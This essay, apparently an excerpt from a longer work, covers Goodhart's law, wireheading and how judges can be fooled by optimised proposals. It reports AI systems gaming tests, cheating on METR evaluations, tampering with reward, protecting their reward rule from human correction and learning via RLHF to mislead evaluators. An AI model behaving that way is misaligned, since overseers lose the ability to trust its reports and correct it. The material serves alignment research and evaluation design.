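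Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of the value and follows one of a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected value of whatever passes the threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If instead the error has a very light tail and value has no upper limit, that expected value increases without limit. They note that picking at random above a threshold could describe a satisficer, so a satisficer who sets the threshold extremely high does no better than a maximiser.

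El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly found that high scores remain fairly good evidence of value when errors are normally distributed, but that score and value are negatively correlated among the highest scorers when both value and error follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail. In that case, a slightly less impressive world is the better choice.

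Both results are of little help when the error depends on a world's value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which thin tails are not enough. An inspector judges very good and very bad worlds perfectly but makes large, unbiased errors about middling ones, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A very high score can go to a superb world or to a middling one that she overrates, and the second case is far more common. Kwa and colleagues calculate that the expected value of the top scorers tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the best of the middling worlds need the least overrating to score that high, but either way she should expect a top-scoring world to be middling. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

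It is hard to say which kind of error a human inspector makes. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers by how much people would probably like them. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. By their theorem, pursuing high scores should be safe if the tails are light and the errors are independent of the true quality. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when a chatbot pursues such scores too hard, the true quality of its answers starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, and that whatever raised the score also lowered the quality.

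### Appearances that cost something

Armstrong's answer to the commenter was similar. He wrote that pushing a world's score as high as possible probably diverts effort and energy that could have made the world good. If actual value is apples and the score counts bananas, the world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples.

Suppose a world has a budget of 100 to divide between *a*, which the inspector can see, and *b*, which she can't. The visible part might be clean streets and cheerful faces, and the invisible part people's freedom to leave. The world's value is √(*ab*), so it needs both. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 50.

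The inspector's score is *a*. If she maximises it, she gets *a* = 100 and *b* = 0, so the value is √(100 × 0) = 0. If she accepts any world with *a* of at least 40 and picks one at random, the average value is about 41. The next table gives the result for other standards, assuming every value of *a* is equally common.

| Lowest *a* she accepts | Average value of the worlds that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
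| 40 | 41 |
| 60 | 37 |
| 80 | 28 |
| 90 | 20 |
| 99 | 7 |
| 100 | 0 |

The commenter's argument fails here because the highest-scoring world is the worst one available, and chance had nothing to do with it. One reader of the essay described the general pattern. Among ordinary worlds, seeming good and being good go together, as they do in this model until *a* reaches 50. After that, the easy improvements are gone and making the world better gets harder and harder, but exploiting a bias in the inspector's judgement is no harder than before. A search for higher scores therefore starts to select worlds that exploit the bias.

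The highest-scoring world is a complete disaster only because the inspector can't see *b* at all. Suppose she has some slight sense of it, and her score is *a*⁰·⁹*b*⁰·¹. The highest-scoring world then has *a* = 90 and *b* = 10, and its value is 30. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the highest-scoring world is worth about 46, which beats the 41 she gets by picking at random from worlds with *a* of at least 40. The break-even weight on *b* is about 0.21. Maximising can therefore be the better policy even with an imperfect measure, but the measure must give some weight to everything important.

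She can't see *b*, so she can't check its weight directly. A commenter suggested a test in which she gives the machine only half of the list of everything she wants and sees how often the worlds it finds also satisfy the other half. If they usually do, the good things on her list tend to come together, as they did for the car. If they rarely do, she has found a trade-off and should stop maximising. The test is sensible, but it only covers wants she can write down, and those she has never thought of may not follow the same pattern.

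### Goodhart's law and its variants

Armstrong calls the problem of marketing worlds a version of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing, in 1975, about statistical regularities that break down when people try to use them for control. Adding another check doesn't solve the problem, because the check becomes one of the inspection criteria, and the search will find worlds that pass it too.

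In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

- **Regressional.** The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scorers are partly lucky. If you pick basketball players by height alone, you will get tall players who are not the best players. The model with ordinary errors is a case of this.
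- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. In the budget model, *a* is a good guide up to 50 and a bad one after that.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of long answers, which may be better on average because they are more informative. Padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.
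- **Adversarial.** Somebody who knows the measure games it, as the malicious designer of a siren world does.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian adjustment deals with it. This holds when the errors are ordinary and the inspector knows their size. Heavy-tailed errors are regressional too, but adjusting for them only shows that she has learned almost nothing. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because she can't see from worlds in the usual range that the relationship changes outside it. For example, an inspector who had seen only worlds with *a* below 50 would have excellent evidence that more *a* is better.

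Armstrong's example of the wired-up smiles is a causal case, because happiness makes people smile but smiling on a wire doesn't make them happy.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between maximising and picking at random in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016). The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available options by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so with *q* = 0.1 it picks from the best-looking tenth.

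The advantage is that she can calculate a limit on the harm. If she draws at random from the top tenth, her chance of getting any particular option is at most ten times what it would be in a random draw from all the options. For a top fraction *q*, it is at most 1/*q* times as high, and the same limit applies to her chance of getting a decoy. With Armstrong's figures, a *q* of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ keeps the chance of a decoy below about 10⁻²⁰, as satisficing does. With 10⁻¹¹⁸ the limit is 1 per cent, and with 10⁻¹²⁰ there is no protection left.

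The guarantee is only as good as the random draw it starts from. If nine worlds in ten were decoys, even the best quantilizer would usually return a decoy. The guarantee also doesn't ensure a good result. In the budget model, picking from the top 60 per cent gives an average value of 41, but picking from the top 10 per cent gives only 20, about half what she would get by drawing a world at random from all of them. To choose *q* well, she has to know roughly where her measure stops working.

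One commenter was "kinda horrified" by these remedies because they amount to doing the wrong thing less effectively. If the inspector knows that her measure is incomplete and can fix it, it seems right that she should. But she may have to choose before she has found everything it leaves out, and in the budget model a deliberately half-hearted search beats a thorough one by 41 to 0.

Armstrong later moved some way towards the commenter's view. A reader asked whether he now saw siren and marketing worlds as a warning only against naive optimisation, and not against optimisation that carefully models one's own uncertainty. He appears to have largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still help with any remaining errors.

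### Making the evaluation as strong as the search

Armstrong took the idea for the essay partly from a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had suggested defining "good" as whatever a certain idealised process of human reflection would conclude. Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that he didn't see why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. His proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to find good worlds.

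Armstrong answered that a strong search requires only a powerful AI, while a strong evaluation requires solving the problem of what is valuable, and that we are likely to have the AI before the solution. Christiano replied that if a hypothetical process defines what is good, neither the search nor the evaluation presupposes an AI.

Christiano and Armstrong are partly talking about different things. Christiano is right that a search need not be stronger than the evaluation. If the inspector could think about each world for as long as the search took to find it, the gap between A(w) and V(w) might stay small however many worlds she looked at. Armstrong is describing what happens when she can't. Drawing ten times as many worlds makes the search stronger without improving her judgement.

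Their exchange suggests matching the length of the search to the quality of the evaluation. The risk shown in Armstrong's table is small for a committee that compares five proposals and studies each for a year. It is much greater if a machine first narrows 10¹²⁰ proposals down to five for the committee to study, even though the committee's review would look the same.

### When maximising happiness leads to the wire

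Suppose the inspector wants people to be happy and measures this by asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In the best ordinary worlds the average might be 9, because people still quarrel, fall ill and lose their parents. In a world of implants it could be 10. If she chooses the world with the highest average, she will choose the implant world, even if 999 of the 1,000 worlds that score above 8 are ordinary ones. If she instead picks at random among those 1,000, her chance of choosing the implant world is one in a thousand.

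Maximising reported happiness leads to wireheading when the wire is among the options, it raises reports above anything an ordinary life can produce, and her measure doesn't count the friendships and projects it displaces. This is the budget model with reported happiness as *a*. Satisficing helps only while ordinary worlds outnumber wired ones among the acceptable worlds. If implants were a much cheaper way to get people above 8 than decent work and good company, most of the acceptable worlds might contain them, and she would probably still end up with a wired world.

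A hedonist will say that the search has worked in this case, because if pleasure is all that matters and the reports are accurate, the world with the highest reports is the best one. But even a hedonist should be uneasy about a scale that stops at 10. People who feel real bliss would report 10, but so might people who merely crave the current, people who are afraid to give any other answer, and puppets. The inspector has no reason, by her measure, to prefer the first group, and the others may be easier to produce.

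Whether she adds the reports up or averages them also matters. An average rises if the world leaves out anyone likely to be unhappy, and one blissful person scores as well as ten billion blissful people. A total is highest when as many people as possible report 10, which favours people who each use very few resources, such as brains in vats. She could also require people to report that they have friends, but a current that makes everything seem wonderful may make them report that too. She would do better to require only that reports of happiness reach some decent level, say 8, and then choose among the qualifying worlds by looking at what the people in them do all day.

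## Judging when the agent controls the evidence

Looking at what people do all day helps the inspector only if she sees what they really do. In disguised bliss, she watches ten billion people going to work and meeting their friends, but the designer controls everything she sees. AI researchers face a similar problem when a program wireheads itself by taking control of the signal that should measure its success.

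Such a program might mislead only itself, or it might mislead the people who judge it. The second possibility is more dangerous for the inspector, but the research began with programs that mislead themselves.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device they called the delusion box. An agent here is a program that acts on its environment and receives observations in return. The box sits between the two and can alter the observations before they reach the agent. At each step, the agent acts on the environment and also gives the box a rule for altering the observations. The rule at first leaves them unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would change the rule.

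The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and tries to maximize the total. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever, but it first has to believe that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P* × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if a world without a box would always give full reward. So the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

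The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the real task takes 11 steps but the box can produce the right observations in one. The agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is complicated, so the agent sets the box to show something monotonous and predicts that.

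The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that does not fool itself for long. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Watching the output of its own rule would teach it nothing more about the world behind the box, so it prefers to observe that world directly.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard accepted this result with reservations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he pointed out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and that a knowledge-seeking agent is too specialised to help people who want a machine to do something else. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that the argument may depend on the box being unable to produce truly random observations, because such observations would keep surprising the agent. An agent that cares only about knowledge also has no reason to care about anyone's welfare,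 and might find the ten billion people's misery just as informative as their happiness.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but note that the agent can replace its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. That makes it like the people in open bliss, who can know exactly what is going on around them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, so they are more like the occupant of Nozick's tank.

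Unlike Niven's starving addicts, a perfectly rational wirehead with something to lose would look after itself and guard its power supply. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent gets full reward for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is to protect that code, and it acts exactly like an agent built only to survive.

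### Changing the rule or changing the view

The delusion box changes what an agent observes. An agent might instead change the rule that turns its observations into reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the first input tampering and the second reward-function tampering, and illustrate both with a program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid.

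Its designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks outside. The reward is

*R* = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area),

and the designers intend *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. But they have made a mistake, and the program starts with a rule that rewards rocks instead. If it visits a square where the user stands, the user corrects the rule. If it steps on certain other squares, it changes *a* or *b* itself. A program that simply maximises the reward it receives will set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks, it would receive a reward of 3, although by the intended rule it has earned 1 − 2 = −1.

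In the example of input tampering, the rule is correct, but the program can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It covers its view with them and then goes to the goal area, which now looks full of diamonds.

As a remedy for reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues also discuss having the program judge every possible future by the rule it has *now*. The program then gains nothing by changing the rule, because a future full of rocks scores no better under the present rule even if a later rule would reward it. Ruth judged in the same way at forty, when she refused the implant even though she would come to want it.

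Her case also shows the drawback. If the program takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever rule it has then, it will protect its present rule, including from people who want to correct it. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if its present rule would always guide it. This version doesn't avoid the user or change its own rule, and it collects diamonds after the user corrects the rule. It accepts correction only because its plans ignore that the rule might change, and it would be strange to ask a person to plan that way.

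### Valuing a reading and valuing what it measures

Neither version prevents input tampering, because a program can keep the right rule and still feed it false information. The remedy is to make the program value the state of the world and treat its observations only as evidence about that state.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a simple way to express the difference between valuing a reward reading and valuing what the reading is about. Let *x* be the reward the environment gives, and let *d*(*x*) be the reading, the reward the agent sees. Without delusion, *d*(*x*) = *x*. Under complete delusion, *d*(*x*) = 1 whatever *x* is. An agent that values the reading will try to reach complete delusion, but an agent that values what the reading is about has no reason to, because a reading that would be 1 in any case is not evidence of anything.

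Hibbard explained the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judged how they were doing from his model of the world, which he had built from what he saw and heard. He cared about the dogs, so he would avoid a device that showed him happy dogs, because it would distort his model without helping them. He proposed that machines should likewise calculate the value of a situation from their model of the world.

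A reward that depends on the program's beliefs could work in the grid. The program saw where the diamonds were before it put anything on its lens, so it can go on believing they are there and get no credit for the fakes. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward rule can interpret those beliefs correctly and the program's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the agent's model of the world must also be accurate. He imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head, but he thinks an agent that confused would have simpler problems than wireheading.

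A program that values the state of the world may have a reason to deceive us, even though it has none to deceive itself. It needs an accurate picture of its surroundings to get what it values, but if people would stop it once they found out what it was doing, it might do better if they had an inaccurate one. The designer of a siren world, for example, knows exactly how much the people in it suffer and hides it from us.

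### What counts as wireheading in a machine

It is hard to define wireheading in a way that covers these examples without covering every failure. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a machine rewarded for raising atmospheric pressure. The machine is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its internal counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or seizes the world's barometers and makes them read high. Armstrong thinks it is also wireheading if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it wouldn't be wireheading, because the pressure really would have gone up.

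Armstrong says an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure the goal but no longer does. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. He accepts that this definition leaves some cases unclear. If the domes grew until they merged into one dome around the planet, the machine would stop wireheading at some point, but nobody could say exactly when.

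The definition also depends on what the goal is, so Armstrong says that wireheading is in the eye of the beholder. Suppose a machine is meant to make ten billion people happy and gives them all implants. The machine has succeeded if the goal was pleasure and the implants produce it, but if the goal was a good life, of which pleasure is only a sign, it has wireheaded by taking control of a narrow channel in each person's head. People who disagree about hedonism will disagree about whether the machine has wireheaded, even if they all accept Armstrong's definition.

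One reader of his post preferred to avoid the word. He used "reward gaming" for exploiting a mistake in the process that computes an agent's reward, and "reward tampering" for changing that process. Even this distinction can be hard to apply. In a case from a later discussion, a program had to make a computation run faster, and it changed the timer to report zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the process that computes the reward. Someone else in the discussion thought the timer was more like a camera, which would make this a case of false input.

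### Whether trained programs want reward at all

The ideal agents in these examples maximise reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that people were wrong to expect programs that learn from reward to do the same. He calls something a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

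Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as a tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot has never received reward for thinking about the button. If it later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would then have a reason not to press the button. He thinks most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, because they already care about other things.

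He doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible. Some people do seem to care about reward for its own sake, and he limits his argument to certain common training methods. He has since become less confident in part of it. A language model first learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes writing about reward and about machines that pursue it. Later training with rewards could therefore strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward.

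Some evidence supports Turner. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, deliberately trained language models on flawed rewards and then gave them a chance to change their own reward. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. But by 2025, coding models had often been found using simpler tricks, such as writing in the answers a test expected instead of writing a working program. Turner replies that these models were finding unintended ways to pass the test, which doesn't show that the reward signal itself was their goal.

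He is right that the motives differ, and knowing a model's motive would help predict what it will do in a new situation. The motive matters less when deciding whether to accept the program, because the program fails in the same way whether the model wrote it to get reward, to pass the test, or with no goal at all.

### Teaching a machine with smiles

In 2001, Hibbard proposed a way to make machines value human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward the powerful machines.

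Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed a very poor version of his idea. He argued that any machine that powerful could have a recogniser better than a human, and no human would mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

Hibbard's reply deals with that case, but Yudkowsky's worry was more general. A recogniser is trained on photographs and recordings of ordinary people, and many rules would sort those examples correctly. Some of those rules would also give high scores to things unlike anything in the examples. The machine might understand what its designers had meant and still pursue whatever scored highest, because the recogniser, rather than their intentions, determines its values.

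Suppose Hibbard is right that the recogniser could identify happiness as well as a person can. The machine would then have to produce something that people would take for happiness, which could be either real happiness or a good enough imitation. Experiments can test whether a machine can learn to produce the imitation without anyone intending it to.

### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

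Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches them to score highly with a reward model that predicts how much people will like an answer. The score is a proxy for human approval, and approval is a proxy for what is good, so the training can go wrong through Goodhart's law at either stage.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to detect. They used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their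 own tests on it. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from a model before or after this training.

The question-answering model went through the training twice, once with a score based on judgements of this task and once with a score based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, passing the two easiest tests was a simple substitute for human approval.

| | Judges' approval after training | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
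|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific score | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general score | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. With the task-specific score, judges of the trained model did worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges weren't being lazy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read. Nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, so the result resembled a marketing world more than a siren world.

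Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still consider it clearly true in theory that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in practice.

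The bugs affected how the models learned. The judges may well have accepted as many wrong answers as Wen and colleagues recorded, so the study can still show that careful people miss convincing errors when they have little time. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such errors, and it doesn't establish that a rise of 24 percentage points is the usual effect of RLHF.

### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

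A more recent case shows how much a judge's conclusion can depend on how she treats evidence she knows to be false. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task, not by how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day.

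METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, it means that a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
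- If METR leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which may make the model seem less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would make the model seem more capable than it is. The highest figure measures how often the model could get a passing mark by any means. That might interest someone worried about what the model could get away with, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work the model can do.

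METR also found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had detected its model's bad behaviour and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become *more* concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen OpenAI's current model reason about being in a test. An inspector who finds no faults in a proposed world has the same difficulty, because the world may be good or its faults may be well hidden.

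### What a judge can check

METR still judged GPT-5.6 Sol, using other test scores and the long-term trend in what such models can do, and concluded that it was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Evidence from elsewhere is valuable because the same trick is less likely to have affected it. Suppose the inspector has three checks, and each misses a bad world one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same interviews, they may all miss it one time in ten, because one well-rehearsed lie could get past them all.

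Two checks can be less independent than they seem. The other scores that METR used came from OpenAI, which also had a legal right to review the report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. To avoid a similar dependence, the inspector should collect some of her evidence without going through the designer. She should also keep at least one measure out of the process that selects the worlds, because a measure that helped choose a world can't independently confirm that the choice was good.

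She can also wait and see how a design works in practice. A program that impresses a judge for ten minutes may fail in its first week of use. A whole future is harder to try out, but she could begin with one town and a plan for ending the trial. This would expose many marketing worlds, because a design made only to impress her may fail once people live in it. But a malicious designer who knew about the trial could make its first ten years delightful. She therefore learns most from a trial when the designer doesn't know how long it will last, or would lose too much by behaving well for that long.

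Finally, she can test her own judgement on cases where somebody already knows the truth. Wen and colleagues could count their judges' mistakes only because the questions had known answers. Suppose half the answers she sees are right, and she approves 80 per cent of these. If she also approves 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then about 73 per cent of the answers she approves are right (0.40/(0.40 + 0.15)). If she approves 48 per cent of the wrong ones, the figure falls to about 62 per cent. She would feel equally sure of herself in both cases and can't tell them apart without an answer key.

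To test how well an inspector judges possible futures, somebody would have to design some bad worlds and mix them with good ones. The results would be useful but would probably overstate her accuracy. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model whose makers had deliberately planted bad behaviour. It did little better than guessing on their own models, whose misleading answers nobody had planned. If the inspector misses one in ten of the bad worlds her colleagues design, she should expect to miss a larger share of those that a cleverer designer made or that nobody designed.
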